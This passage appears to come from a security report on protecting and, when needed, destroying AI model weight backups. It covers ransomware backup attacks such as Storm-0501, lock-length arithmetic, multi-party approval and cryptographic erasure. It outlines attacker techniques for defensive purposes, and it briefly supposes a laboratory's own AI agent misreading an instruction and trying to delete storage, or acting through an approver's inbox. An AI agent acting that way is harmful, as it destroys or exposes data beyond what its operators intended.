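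Sophos' *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes* reports a research agency's survey of 2,974 IT and security staff. Victims whose backups were compromised were almost twice as likely to pay the ransom, and their overall recovery costs were eight times higher. These findings call for some caution because Sophos sells protection against such attacks. The survey covered only organisations that ransomware had already hit, so it can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is. Losing the backups may not explain the whole difference in cost, since an intruder able to reach them had probably done more damage elsewhere too.

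SC Media's *Compromised backups send ransomware recovery costs soaring* reports that ransomware attackers' attempts to compromise backups succeeded 79% of the time at energy utilities but only 30% at IT and technology companies. An AI laboratory probably resembles the technology companies more closely. Even so, a 30% chance of losing the backups in such an attack is high for a file that cost tens of millions of dollars to produce.

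Backups often do work. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a later survey of 2,158 victims, 66% of those whose data was encrypted restored it from backups, up from 54% a year earlier. In the same group, 48% paid a ransom, so some victims did both.

Incident investigators report the same behaviour by attackers. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), a vice president at Google Cloud, summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, the company's incident-response business. He describes ransomware groups shifting towards "recovery denial", in which they attack backup systems as well as encrypting live data. Some delete backup files directly from cloud storage. He recommends keeping backups in immutable storage and separating them from a company's main directory of user accounts.

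### Storm-0501

Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes in detail one such attack, on a large company with several subsidiaries, and how locks performed against it. Storm-0501 is Microsoft's name for a criminal group that used conventional ransomware against US school districts in 2021. By 2025, it was extorting companies with no ransomware program, using only the ordinary commands of their cloud accounts.

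The group had already taken over part of the company's internal network. It tried to log in to the cloud as several privileged users but failed because their accounts required a second authentication factor. It then found an account that didn't belong to a person, had the highest administrative role in one of the company's cloud directories, and had no second factor registered. The group reset that account's password on the internal network, and the company's software copied the new password to the cloud. When the login page prompted for a second factor, the group registered its own.

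The group used one more command to gain control over access to all the company's Azure subscriptions, the units that hold its data and machines. It made itself their owner and surveyed them, including their backups and the protections on them. It exposed storage accounts to the internet and copied their contents to its own machines. It started deleting disk snapshots, restore points, storage accounts and containers of backups only after it had copied this data.

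Some deletions failed because of resource locks, which guard against accidental deletion, and immutability policies, Azure's version of a retention lock. The group managed to remove several of these protections and continued deleting. Microsoft doesn't explain why some policies could be removed, but they had probably never been locked. Data under the remaining policies survived. The group encrypted it with its own key and deleted the key, but Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable, by default for 90 days. The group then sent its ransom demand over Microsoft Teams from an employee's account.

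The attack shows both the value of locks and their limits. A properly locked policy stopped a group with every permission the company could grant from deleting the locked copies. But the group stole the data before it deleted anything, which no lock could have prevented. If the storage had held model weights, the locked copies would have saved the company from retraining, but the group would still have had the model.

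Attackers who destroy data often steal it too. In the cases behind Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), investigators confirmed theft in about half of the ransomware attacks. Across all types of attack, the theft came a little over three days after the attack began and less than two hours before anyone detected it. A laboratory that deletes its checkpoints when it detects an attack will therefore usually be too late to stop the theft. Deleting each checkpoint earlier, once it is no longer worth keeping, helps more, but a long lock prevents this.

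A lock works against any login, whether it is used by human attackers such as Storm-0501 or by a laboratory's own AI agent. If an agent misread an instruction and tried to empty a storage account, the lock would block that too.

### How long intruders stay undetected

A lock must last at least as long as an attack could go unnoticed. Security firms measure this as dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's arrival and detection. Kutscher puts the global median for 2025 at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases and learned of the intrusion from someone else in the rest.

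Sophos's figure is much lower, a median of three days across 661 cases handled between November 2024 and October 2025. The median was two days for customers whose networks Sophos was already monitoring and five for organisations that called it in after an incident. Most cases came from monitored networks, and 84% came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. A small firm with round-the-clock monitoring should detect intruders quickly. A leading AI laboratory has a larger network and attracts more patient attackers, so 14 days is the safer starting point.

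Some intruders stay much longer. Kutscher reports a median of 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who obtain jobs under false identities. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, malware that hides in network equipment, went undetected for nearly 400 days. A defender who plans around a single dwell time is therefore choosing which attackers to plan for.

### Working out the length of the lock

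The laboratory can set a short lock instead of one long one, and have a script renew it regularly until the laboratory no longer wants the checkpoint. It then stops the renewals and waits for the lock to expire.

Suppose a lock lasts L days, and the script resets it to the full L days every r days. In the worst case, an intruder takes over and stops the script just before a renewal is due, when the lock has only L − r days left. The laboratory needs D days to notice and R days to respond, which means regaining control of the storage and renewing the lock. The lock must outlast both periods, so L − r must be at least D + R. Rearranged, this gives:

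**L = D + R + r**

This is the shortest safe lock, and it also limits how long the laboratory must wait to delete a checkpoint. The wait is L days if the laboratory decides to delete it just after a renewal, and L − r days if it decides just before one.

If the detection time D is 14 days (Mandiant's median), response takes seven days, and the lock is renewed daily, then the lock period is L = 14 + 7 + 1 = 22 days. If an intruder stops the renewals, the lock has at least 21 days left. Staff find the intrusion on day 14 and have until day 21 to renew the lock.

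With ten checkpoints under such locks, the worst case is ten copies that the laboratory can't delete for 22 days each, or 220 copy-days. Under a fixed 90-day lock, the worst case is 900 copy-days. This comparison slightly overstates the renewed lock's advantage, because fixed locks run down. Ten checkpoints saved at different times over the past 90 days would have about 45 days left on average, or 450 copy-days, while the renewed locks would stay between 210 and 220. But in the last three weeks of a fixed lock, an intruder who behaves like the one in the example can wait for it to expire.

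Copy-days are a rough measure of exposure because they don't account for how many vaults hold the copies. Storing ten checkpoints in ten vaults instead of one gives a thief ten places to break into, but the copy-days stay the same.

The response time needs the most thought, because a laboratory can't get it from a survey. RAND expects a laboratory to have qualified staff on call at all hours from SL2 upwards, and renewing a lock takes seconds once they have a working login. Evicting an intruder who has captured the administrators' accounts takes much longer, and Sophos found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours. A laboratory can shorten the response by keeping an emergency login for the backup storage that doesn't depend on its main directory. It should then time a practice run, since the seven-day figure is only an assumption.

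Copying the checkpoint to safety may not be realistic. At the one megabyte per second considered earlier, transferring a two-terabyte checkpoint off-site would take longer than the 22-day lock lasts. Renewing the lock in place avoids the transfer.

The renewal interval r should be short because renewing takes little work. Weekly renewal would lengthen the lock to 28 days. An S3 event hold, which rolls the deletion date forward continuously, in effect reduces r to zero and the lock to 21 days. But if the renewal script breaks and nobody notices, the checkpoint eventually loses its protection, whereas an event hold that nobody remembers to release keeps the checkpoint undeletable indefinitely. The script is therefore better for a dangerous model that the laboratory could bear to lose, and the event hold for a harmless one that it couldn't.

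The lock length also determines how often a laboratory can lock a new checkpoint. With 22-day locks, locking one checkpoint a day means 22 locked copies at each site, even without renewals. Locking one every four days means five or six. If a training run costs $78 million, the reported figure for GPT-4, and lasts 100 days, each day of computing costs $780,000. With a checkpoint locked every four days, an attacker who destroyed everything except the locked copies would set the run back by at most four days, or about $3.1 million. That is a large loss, but it may be worth risking to have at least 16 fewer copies of a dangerous model at each site that nobody can delete.

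### Testing the formula against harder cases

With the response time and renewal interval unchanged, the published dwell times give very different locks.

| Source of the detection time | D (days) | L (days) | Worst case for ten checkpoints (copy-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos, monitored networks | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Sophos, all cases | 3 | 11 | 110 |
| Mandiant, all cases | 14 | 22 | 220 |
| Mandiant, espionage | 122 | 130 | 1,300 |
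| Mandiant, BRICKSTORM | about 400 | about 408 | about 4,080 |

**Intruders who stay hidden for longer.** Half the intrusions lasted at least the median of 14 days, but a 22-day lock fails less than half the time because it starts to run down only when somebody stops the renewals, which may be long after the intruder arrives. A spy who reads files for 122 days and leaves the renewal script alone doesn't shorten the lock.

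Planning for 122 or 400 days would also be counterproductive, because spies mostly want to copy the weights, and a 130-day lock would keep old checkpoints available to them for months after the laboratory had finished with them. The longer lock makes sense only against an intruder who can stop the renewals without anyone noticing for months, and preventing that is easier.

**Stopped renewals.** The laboratory can read each file's deletion date from a separate account that the storage administrators don't control. If any date is less than 21 days away, a renewal has failed. This check should reveal an attack on the locks within a day. In theory, that would reduce D to one day and the lock to nine, but the shorter lock would depend on an alarm that an intruder might silence. Keeping D at 14 days gives somebody almost two weeks to notice the attack by other means.

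The check has to cover every file, because engineers usually split a large checkpoint into many files and S3 locks each one separately. If the script skips one file for three weeks, an intruder can delete it, and the rest of the checkpoint may be useless.

**Tampered weights.** An intruder may damage a model without deleting it, for example by uploading altered weights under the same name as the good ones. S3 keeps the good version with its own lock. But if the script renews the lock only on the newest version of each file, it will protect the altered weights and let the lock on the good ones expire. An intruder who has waited 22 days can then delete the good version. Here D is the time it takes someone to notice that the model has changed, which could be months if the change is subtle.

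For a finished model, the laboratory can use a hash to detect tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. The weights of a finished model should never change, so a daily comparison reveals any tampering within a day, and the script can renew the lock on the exact version whose hash matches. RAND similarly recommends that, at SL3, laboratories keep a read-only, hashed reference copy of the software that guards the weights, compare working copies against it frequently and investigate any mismatch.

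Hashes don't help during training, because the weights are supposed to change. If an intruder poisons the training data in week three, every later checkpoint is damaged, yet each has a valid hash. The only remedy is to keep a checkpoint from before the damage, and the laboratory can't know in advance which one it will need. Locking one checkpoint from each month until someone has tested the finished model would cover most cases and require a few extra copies.

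To decide which checkpoint is the last good one, investigators need records of who accessed the data and when. Kutscher warns that with standard 90-day log retention, victims of a 400-day intrusion cannot trace how it started. Unlike weights, logs can safely stay locked for two years.

### Locks that someone makes too long

Nobody can undo an extension to a compliance lock, so a user who lengthens one, by mistake or on purpose, can do lasting harm. Because the renewal script needs permission to extend locks, at least one login can always make a checkpoint undeletable for decades.

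The most likely cause of an overly long lock is a programming error. For example, a script that should set the lock to 22 days from today might instead add 22 days to the existing date. Each daily run then extends the lock by another 22 days. After a month, the checkpoint is locked for almost two more years, and a check for locks that are too short won't catch the error.

An intruder could do the same deliberately. *The risks of S3 Object Lock* (Keinan, 2025) describes an attacker who breaks into a company's cloud account, creates a bucket with a long compliance lock and fills it with huge files or with material that is illegal to possess. The company then pays thousands to tens of thousands of dollars a month to store files it can't remove. Closing the account would remove them, but moving everything else to a new account can take weeks or months. Keinan, who works for the cloud consultancy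 DoiT, presents this as a possible attack and cites no actual case.

If an intruder extended the lock on a dangerous model by ten years, the AI laboratory would have to guard the model for that long or close the account, which would be a bigger problem than the storage bill. A thief still copying a large checkpoint over a slow connection might do this to keep the file in place. An extortionist could threaten to extend the lock on every model the laboratory has been ordered to delete.

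On AWS, a bucket policy can use the condition s3:object-lock-remaining-retention-days to set the shortest and longest retention periods that S3 will accept. With the maximum at 22 days, S3 would reject the faulty script's first wrong request, and the laboratory would see the error on day one. The maximum should equal the calculated L, because an intruder could use any extra days to lock files for longer. Before relying on this limit, the laboratory should try to exceed it with a worthless file in a bucket set up the same way, and include event holds in the test if it uses them.

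This limit is part of the bucket's policy, which an administrator of the account can usually edit. An intruder with an administrator's login could remove the limit, extend the lock to 2126 and put the limit back. The limit therefore has to be set somewhere the account's own administrators can't change it.

Keinan uses a resource control policy, a rule that a company sets centrally for all its AWS accounts. His forbids everyone except named users, such as the security team, to enable Object Lock. A laboratory could adapt this to forbid locks everywhere except in its backup account, and could also put the 22-day maximum in the central policy if AWS accepts it there. These policies don't apply to the management account, which the company uses to run the others, so locked checkpoints shouldn't be stored there and very few people should be able to log in to it.

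Even if nobody can remove the 22-day maximum on each lock, an intruder who steals the script's login can renew the lock every day, just as the script does. The checkpoint then can't be deleted until up to 22 days after the laboratory revokes the login's permission to extend the lock. A laboratory that decides to destroy a model should therefore first revoke every login's permission to extend the model's lock, and then confirm that the deletion date has stopped moving.

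## Allowing early deletion through several people, a delay or a vendor

Even with the 22-day lock worked out above, a laboratory that finds a checkpoint dangerous may have to guard it for another three weeks. Some backup systems let an administrator delete locked data sooner, but only with a second person's approval, after a waiting period during which somebody can object, or with the vendor's help.

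### Governance mode and its bypass permission

S3 Object Lock's governance mode, unlike its compliance mode, allows early deletion. Most users can't delete a locked file, but a user with the s3:BypassGovernanceRetention permission can delete it or change its lock by adding the header x-amz-bypass-governance-retention:true to the request. S3 deletes the file immediately, so destroying it takes as long as reaching someone with the permission and running the commands.

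The extra line protects against mistakes, because a clean-up script that omits it can't delete a locked checkpoint even if the script's login has the permission. But AWS notes that the S3 console, the website where customers manage their files, includes the line by default. An administrator who has the permission and is tidying up files in a browser could therefore delete a locked checkpoint without meaning to override the lock.

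The permission also lets its holder remove a lock without deleting the file. VAST Data's storage follows the same rules, and according to its *Managing Object Locking via S3 Client Requests*, a user with the permission can replace a lock with an empty one. An intruder could strip the locks from every checkpoint one evening and delete the files a week later from a login that lacks the bypass permission. The daily check of deletion dates described earlier should catch this if it raises an alarm when a date is missing.

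As with a legal hold, the main weakness is that an attacker who takes over an administrator's account can usually use it to grant themselves the bypass permission. A laboratory can prevent this with a central policy, like Keinan's, that denies the bypass to everyone except one emergency role. The protection then depends on the security of the management account.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, also expects organisations to keep a way around backup restrictions for emergencies. Its Essential Eight is a set of basic security measures, including regular backups. The agency's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017), which it updates regularly, sets requirements at three levels. At Level One, ordinary users can't modify or delete backups. Level Two extends the ban to administrators other than those who run the backups, and Level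 Three extends it to backup administrators until the retention period ends.

Level Three still falls short of compliance mode. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight assessment process guide* tells assessors that only "break glass" accounts, which are emergency accounts that nobody uses day to day, should be able to delete a backup early. From Level Two, their passwords must be long, unique, unpredictable and properly managed. But the backup rule doesn't require a second person, so anyone who obtains the emergency password can delete every backup. That is probably acceptable for an ordinary organisation's files, but it is weak protection for a finished model.

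### A second administrator in Azure Backup

NSA and its partners advise organisations to put model weights behind an access control system and limit access to a set of privileged users with "two-person control" and "two-person integrity". In government security, both terms mean that at least two authorised people must take part and each must be able to notice if the other does something wrong.

The rule covers only access to the weights, but the same arrangement can stop one person from destroying a model, as long as software enforces it. A written rule alone would not stop an intruder who has an employee's login.

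Azure Backup, Microsoft's counterpart to AWS Backup, enforces such a rule through multi-user authorization. According to Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard*, this feature divides the work between a backup administrator, who runs the vault, and a security administrator, who owns a separate object called a Resource Guard. Azure accepts certain critical commands only from a user with rights over both the vault and the Guard.

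To set this up, the security administrator creates the Guard and lets the backup administrator view it but not use it. The backup administrator then links the vault to the Guard. When the backup administrator needs to delete a backup, the security administrator temporarily grants them the Backup MUA Operator role. The backup administrator sends the command, Azure checks for the role and deletes the backup, and the security administrator removes the role. Without the feature, a single vault administrator can stop a backup and delete its data immediately, according to Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup*.

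The feature has several weak points:

- **Optional protection.** The Guard always covers two commands, turning off soft delete and removing the Guard's own protection. (Soft delete keeps deleted data recoverable for a while.) Its cover for deleting backups, shortening their retention and disabling immutability is optional. If a laboratory excludes one of these commands, the exclusion applies to every vault linked to that Guard.
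- **The wrong role.** If the security administrator grants the Contributor or Backup MUA Admin role instead, the backup administrator can delete the Guard itself.
- **A forgotten role.** If nobody takes the temporary role away, one person can act alone from then on. Microsoft recommends a tool that grants access for a limited time.
- **Copies outside the vault.** The Guard covers only the backups in the vault. Anyone with access to the research server can still delete the original checkpoint there.

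The Guard's location matters most. A laboratory can put it in the same subscription as the vault, in another subscription, or in another tenant, which is a separate directory of user accounts. Microsoft rates the isolation these give as least, medium and maximum, respectively. Storm-0501, which made itself the owner of all its victim's subscriptions, could probably have granted itself the role on a Guard in any of them. Reaching a Guard in a separate tenant would have required a second break-in, unless that tenant also took its passwords from the internal network the group used to get in.

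An approved deletion may not destroy the weights at once, because soft delete keeps the data for a set period. An administrator can shorten that period, again with approval, unless the organisation has set soft delete to "always on". Approval also can't remove a vault's immutability once it is locked. A laboratory that wants to be able to delete weights quickly from Azure Backup therefore has to leave immutability unlocked and rely on the second administrator for protection. It should also rehearse with a worthless file to find out when the data is actually destroyed, and whether shortening the soft-delete period affects backups that have already been deleted.

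### Team approval in AWS Backup

AWS Backup offers multi-party approval, in which a team votes on sensitive requests, but the team cannot approve early deletion. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists the AWS Backup operations that need a vote: granting access to a vault for restoring data, withdrawing that access, and linking the team to a vault or unlinking it. The feature works with logically air-gapped vaults. These come with a vault lock in compliance mode, according to AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault*, and the team cannot vote to shorten that lock.

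AWS built multi-party approval to help owners regain access to their backups, rather than to delete them. An intruder who captures the root login of the backup account can lock the owner out of backups that are still intact. According to AWS, the owner previously had to go through its support channels to get back in. With multi-party approval, the owner can reach the backups from a different account.

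AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends setting up a second organisation besides the one that holds the vault. An administrator there creates the approval team, sets the minimum number of votes and shares the team with the account that owns the vault. In an emergency, a recovery account in the second organisation requests access, and the team members receive an email and vote on a website. The request ends when enough of them approve or deny it, or when time runs out. If they approve, AWS creates an access point that shows the vault's contents, and the laboratory restores from it. Since May 2026, each approver has also had to enter a six-digit code that AWS sends to their registered email address (AWS, 2026).

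This arrangement lets a thief who controls the recovery account and enough approvers restore a copy of the weights, but it doesn't help a laboratory destroy them. Emailed codes stop a thief who has only the approvers' passwords, but not one who can also read their email. They also won't stop an AI agent that an approver has allowed to manage their inbox. Multi-party approval suits a checkpoint that is expensive to lose and harmless if stolen. For a dangerous model, the laboratory should at least encrypt the checkpoint before backing it up and keep the key where the recovery account can't access it.

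Some of the design is still worth copying. The approvers' accounts are in an organisation that the vault's administrators don't control, requests expire, and nobody can unlink the team from the vault without the team's approval. A laboratory could build a similar process around governance mode, with a team voting before anyone receives the bypass permission. AWS's list doesn't include that permission, so the laboratory would have to supply its own voting software. AWS also cautions that multi-party approval may be a poor choice for urgent operations, and that would apply to a home-made version too.

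### How many approvers

Requiring more approvals makes it harder for an attacker to capture enough logins, but also harder for the laboratory to reach enough approvers. As an illustration, suppose the laboratory has an 80% chance of reaching each approver within an hour, an attacker has a 5% chance of capturing each approver's login, and these chances are independent.

| Votes needed | Chance of assembling enough approvers within an hour | Chance that an attacker captures enough approvers | Approvers an attacker must silence to block deletion |
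|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 80% | 5% | 1 |
| 2 of 2 | 64% | 0.25% | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 90% | 0.73% | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.12% | 3 |

A 3-of-5 team does better than a 2-of-3 team on every measure here, mostly because it has more spare members. The last column matters because a thief may want to keep the laboratory from deleting a checkpoint that the thief is still copying. If there are two approvers and both must agree, the thief can block the deletion by locking one of them out of their account.

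The independence assumption is the weakest part of this calculation. If all five approvers log in through the same directory, an intruder who takes over that directory controls all five accounts, and the chance of that one break-in replaces the 0.12%. The figures for reaching approvers have a similar problem, since all five may be asleep or on the same flight. A laboratory should spread its approvers across time zones and give them logins, and preferably devices, that its main directory doesn't control.

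### Delayed deletion and deletion by the vendor

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, a guide for organisations in general, in November 2024. It offers several ways to make backups resist deletion. The strictest blocks every request to delete or change a backup until a period the owner set in advance has passed. The others allow deletion but make it slow or difficult.

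With soft delete, the system hides deleted data but keeps it in a separate area for a limited period. Customer accounts, and therefore attackers using them, should not be able to delete anything from that area. This protects against ransomware as long as somebody notices the attack before the period ends. Soft delete is a poor way to destroy weights, because the service still holds a recoverable copy after the checkpoint disappears from view.

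With a delay, the service accepts the deletion request, raises an alert and waits an agreed time before deleting anything. The laboratory can work out the length of the delay as it did for a lock, but with much shorter times to notice and respond than the 14 and seven days used earlier. The request itself triggers the alert, so staff don't have to discover a hidden intruder, and cancelling the request is quicker than evicting one. If they need one day to read the alert and two to cancel the request, a three-day delay is enough.

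That figure depends on the alert getting through. An intruder who controls the laboratory's email can delete the warning, so nobody objects during the three days. NCSC says a delay is effective only if the owner is confident that the alert will arrive even when an attacker has compromised the owner's systems. It also asks for alerts about mass deletion requests and changes to retention periods, whether or not they succeed. A laboratory could send these alerts to staff phones through an outside service and require an on-call officer to acknowledge each one.

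If nobody answers a request for approval, the data stays, but if nobody answers an alert about a delayed deletion, the data is deleted. A delay therefore suits a laboratory that would rather lose a checkpoint than be unable to delete it, and it requires staff on duty through every holiday to answer alerts.

NCSC's remaining option is to forbid destructive requests from any of the customer's accounts, including automated ones such as backup software and monitoring tools. For an exceptional deletion, the customer and the backup service have to use a channel they agreed on in advance, outside the customer's normal systems. An attacker who has taken over the customer's network would then need to compromise a separate system too.

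NCSC leaves the details of that channel to the two parties. For customers whose accounts an attacker has disabled, it suggests a separate authorised account or device, or a passphrase that the customer keeps on paper and gives to the service over the phone. The same methods could work for deletion. For example, two executives could each hold half of a passphrase, call the service from numbers on an agreed list, and name the checkpoint. The service would call back on a different number before deleting it.

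Early deletion through a vendor moves much of the risk to the vendor. A convincing caller may deceive its support staff, and an intruder who breaches the vendor may be able to delete every customer's backups. The laboratory also depends on the vendor's working hours, which is a problem if it needs to destroy a dangerous model at night or on a weekend. The contract should state how quickly the vendor must act at any hour, and whether the vendor erases the data or only starts a soft-delete period.

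The vendor can delete the weights without being able to read them. If the laboratory encrypts a checkpoint before handing it over, a corrupt employee at the vendor can destroy the backup but can't steal the model. RAND's limits at SL3 would still rule out many vendors.

With any of these designs, a laboratory can reduce the danger of waiting by cutting off access to the checkpoint before deleting it. NSA and its partners advise organisations to have a way to immediately block suspicious users or disconnect all inbound connections to their AI systems in a major incident. One person on call should be able to do this without anyone's approval, because colleagues can undo a mistake with the loss of only a few hours of work. Deletion is permanent, so it should require several votes or a delay. An intruder could abuse the cut-off to stop research for a day, but losing the model would be much worse.

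### Comparing the designs

| Design | What an attacker must compromise to delete early | Time to destroy | If approvers are unreachable | Whom the owner must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance mode, one person holds the bypass | That person's login or the central administrators' | Minutes | The lock runs to its date | That person and the central administrators |
| Governance mode, a team votes on the bypass | Enough approvers, the voting software or the central administrators | Minutes to hours | The lock runs to its date | The team and the central administrators |
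| Break glass account | The emergency password | Minutes to hours | Anyone who can get the password can still act | Everyone who can get the password |
| Azure Backup, Guard in the same tenant | Both administrators, or the tenant's top administrator | Approval time plus the soft-delete period | Retention runs its course | The tenant's top administrators and Microsoft |
| Azure Backup, Guard in a separate tenant | Administrators in both tenants | Approval time plus the soft-delete period | Retention runs its course | The two administrators not to collude, and Microsoft |
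| AWS Backup with multi-party approval | The vote gives no route, so only whoever can close the account | The rest of the lock, or 90 days after closure if sooner | No effect on deletion | AWS, and the approvers not to leak the data |
| Delayed deletion with alerts | One login, plus the alerts or the people who read them | The delay, perhaps three days | Deletion goes ahead | The staff on call and the storage provider |
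| Deletion by the vendor | The agreed channel, or the vendor itself | Hours to days, depending on the contract | The backup stays | The vendor's staff |

The table assumes the laboratory has set each system up correctly. A system gives little more protection than an ordinary file server if its Guard doesn't cover deletion, or if half the engineering team holds a bypass permission.

### The case against any early exit

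The main objection to these designs is that someone posing as the owner can do whatever the owner can. A storage system checks passwords, codes and votes, but it can't verify who entered them or why. An employee acting under threat passes every check, because the login and the voice on the phone are genuine.

Compliance mode also protects the staff. If nobody at the laboratory can delete the backups, a criminal gains nothing by threatening or bribing the head of infrastructure. A way to delete backups early would also be open to attackers all year, whereas the laboratory may need it once or never.

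The usual reply is that separate identities, enforced delays and checks outside the network make early deletion much harder to abuse. An attacker who needs one password may get it from a single phishing email, but one who needs three approvers in a second directory, and then has to stay unnoticed for three days, has to run several successful operations at the same time. The objection still stands because early deletion remains possible, but its strength depends on who the attacker is.

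The reply is convincing for ordinary ransomware groups. They attack many organisations, and most will probably move on to an easier victim or fall back on threatening to publish what they stole. The reply also holds for a lone insider, a faulty script or an AI agent acting through one person's login, because none of these can supply the second approval.

More patient criminals, such as those the Australian Signals Directorate describes at Level Three, are harder to stop because they work to get around a particular victim's controls and may trick a user into unknowingly helping them. An approver who receives 20 routine requests a day is easy to trick. Approval works better if requests are rare and the approver phones each requester before voting, using a number the approver already had.

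Requiring a vote offers little protection against coercion if armed people can reach enough of the approvers at once, so it helps if the approvers live in different cities. A delay helps more, because the attackers would have to keep control of everyone who could cancel the request until the deletion happened. But a delay also stops an owner who is about to lose a building, and has only an hour to act, from deleting the weights in time. A fast vote by approvers who are somewhere else works better in that case.

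Requiring several people, a delay or a vendor for early deletion is a weak defence against a state that wants to destroy a rival's model. The Australian agency accepts that even Level Three will not stop attackers who can invest enough time, money and effort. A state can attack the approvers, their directory and the vendor together, and it may also have legal power over the vendor. A laboratory that fears this kind of sabotage more than anything else should use a compliance lock and accept that it cannot delete the weights until the lock expires.

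A laboratory can't avoid the choice by keeping one copy in compliance mode and another that can be deleted early. An attacker would have to destroy both copies, which makes the model very safe from sabotage, but the owner would too, and would have to wait for the compliance lock to expire. For a dangerous model that the laboratory may have to destroy quickly, both locked copies must allow early deletion. If each copy has its own team of approvers, in separate directories, an attacker who captures one team can't destroy the model. The owner then has to assemble both teams. With 3-of-5 teams and the assumptions above, the chance of doing that within an hour is 89%, compared with 94% for one team.

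## Encrypting a backup so that destroying its key destroys the weights

A laboratory can keep a checkpoint under a compliance lock and still destroy it within minutes, as long as it locks only an encrypted copy and keeps the key somewhere else. To destroy the model, the laboratory destroys the key and leaves the encrypted copy, or ciphertext, in place until the lock expires. This is cryptographic erasure applied to one checkpoint at a time.

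### Locking the ciphertext and keeping the key outside

Suppose a training job is about to save a checkpoint of two terabytes. The backup takes five steps:

1. A random number generator produces a new key of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. This is the data key, and it encrypts this checkpoint and nothing else.
2. The machine that holds the weights encrypts them in memory, before it writes anything to disk. AES-256, the usual cipher, barely changes the size of a file, so the ciphertext is also about two terabytes.
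3. The machine uploads the ciphertext to storage with a compliance lock.
4. A hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and uses them without revealing them, encrypts the data key under a master key that never leaves the device. Engineers call this wrapping.
5. The laboratory saves the wrapped data key in a small database outside the locked storage, where deletion is possible, and wipes the unwrapped key from the machine's memory.

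To restore the checkpoint, a machine sends the wrapped key to the HSM, gets the data key back and decrypts the file. To destroy the checkpoint, the laboratory deletes every copy of the data key, wrapped or not.

Overwriting a two-terabyte encrypted checkpoint would take more than two hours per copy at 250 megabytes per second, a plausible speed for one hard disk, and the lock prevents it anyway. Overwriting the 32-byte key takes an instant. Under the 22-day lock worked out earlier, the laboratory could have to wait up to the full 22 days to destroy an unencrypted checkpoint. With cryptographic erasure, destruction takes as long as authorising the decision and reaching every copy of the key.

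The lock can also be longer, because it no longer delays destroying the weights. A laboratory that chose 22 days for fear of getting stuck with a dangerous model could lock the ciphertext for a year, long enough to outlast even most intruders who stay hidden for months. The laboratory would then have to guard against someone decrypting old ciphertext, a risk that grows with time.

The laboratory itself should encrypt the checkpoint before uploading it, using a key that the storage provider doesn't manage. Otherwise it could run into S3's ban on changing a locked file's encryption, or Google Cloud's rule against destroying a key that a locked file needs.

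The lock doesn't protect the key, which therefore needs backups and guards of its own.

### Boneh and Lipton's revocable backups

*A Revocable Backup System* (Boneh and Lipton, 1996) described this method for the tape backups of UNIX computers. Deleting a file did not remove it from old tapes, which many institutions kept forever. To erase it from them, an operator had to mount the tapes one by one and could easily miss one. The proposed system instead encrypted each protected file as it was written to tape, and deleted the key when the user wanted the file gone.

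They wanted the data to become inaccessible to everyone, including its owner. In an earlier encrypted file system, the owner held the key and might have to reveal it, for example under a court order. In their system, only the operating system held the key, so the owner could not reveal it once the system had erased it.

Each file has its own key, with a lifetime that the user chooses. When the key expires, the system generates a new one for later backups and adds the old one to a list. When the list is full, the system erases the oldest key to make room. In Boneh and Lipton's example, a user sets a lifetime of one month and keeps 12 old keys. Once a month, the system erases a key that is a year old, which leaves every taped copy of the document from that key's month or earlier unreadable, without any change to the tapes. To restore a file, the system reads the date on the tape and looks up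 the key in use on that date.

The same scheme would suit a training run. If the laboratory encrypts each day's checkpoint with a new key and keeps only the last 30 keys, it can go back up to a month. Checkpoints older than that are unreadable, even if a one-year lock still preserves their ciphertext.

The keys also need a backup, because a disk crash that destroyed them would make every tape useless. But if the system copied the list of keys to tape unencrypted, the old tapes would contain the old keys, and erasing a key from the disk would not make the old backups unreadable. Boneh and Lipton solved this with a master key that changes at every backup. The system encrypts the list under the new master key before copying it to tape, and never writes the master key to tape in readable form. It also erases the previous master key from the list just before the copy. Otherwise each tape would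 contain the master key for the tape before it, and someone with the latest master key could decrypt the lists on all the earlier tapes, one after another.

Deletion therefore takes effect only at the next backup, which replaces the master key. Until then, the most recent tape still has a key list that contains the erased key, and the master key that decrypts the list still exists. With daily backups, the file becomes permanently unrecoverable within 24 hours. A laboratory that needed to act faster could back up the key list immediately, since the list is tiny.

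For the master key, Boneh and Lipton suggested two methods that a site could combine. After each backup, the operator could write the current key on paper or a floppy disk and destroy the copy of the previous key. The site could also use an internet server that generates a new pair of keys every day, a public key that anyone can use to encrypt and a private key that only the server can use to decrypt. The site encrypts its master key with the server's public key and writes the encrypted key on its own tape. After a crash, it sends the encrypted key to the server, which checks the site's identity and decrypts the key. The server erases all but its latest private key, so nobody can later use the server to unlock an old tape. A site that did not trust a single server could split the job among several.

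Two shortcuts in the design would be dangerous for model weights. If a user copied or moved a protected file, the new file lost its protection, because the key information wasn't part of the file. Boneh and Lipton suggested marking the file itself to fix this. The design also let the operator remove keys from the list, perhaps once a year, if their files no longer existed on disk. The system wrote those keys to tape unencrypted, after which nobody could revoke the files. Boneh and Lipton thought this was fine for old files, but a laboratory may have to destroy a model it withdrew two years ago.

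They also described a way to shrink the list, which they credited to the security researcher Steven Bellovin. The system stores only the oldest key it still needs and derives each later key by applying a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. To delete the oldest key, the system replaces it with the next one. This works well when copies expire in order, but it does not suit a laboratory that may have to destroy one checkpoint out of sequence. Anyone who holds the week-six key can compute the week-nine key, so the laboratory could not destroy the week-nine checkpoint without also destroying every earlier one. Independent random keys take up more room, but a thousand of them fit in 32 kilobytes.

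### The objection that keys are data too

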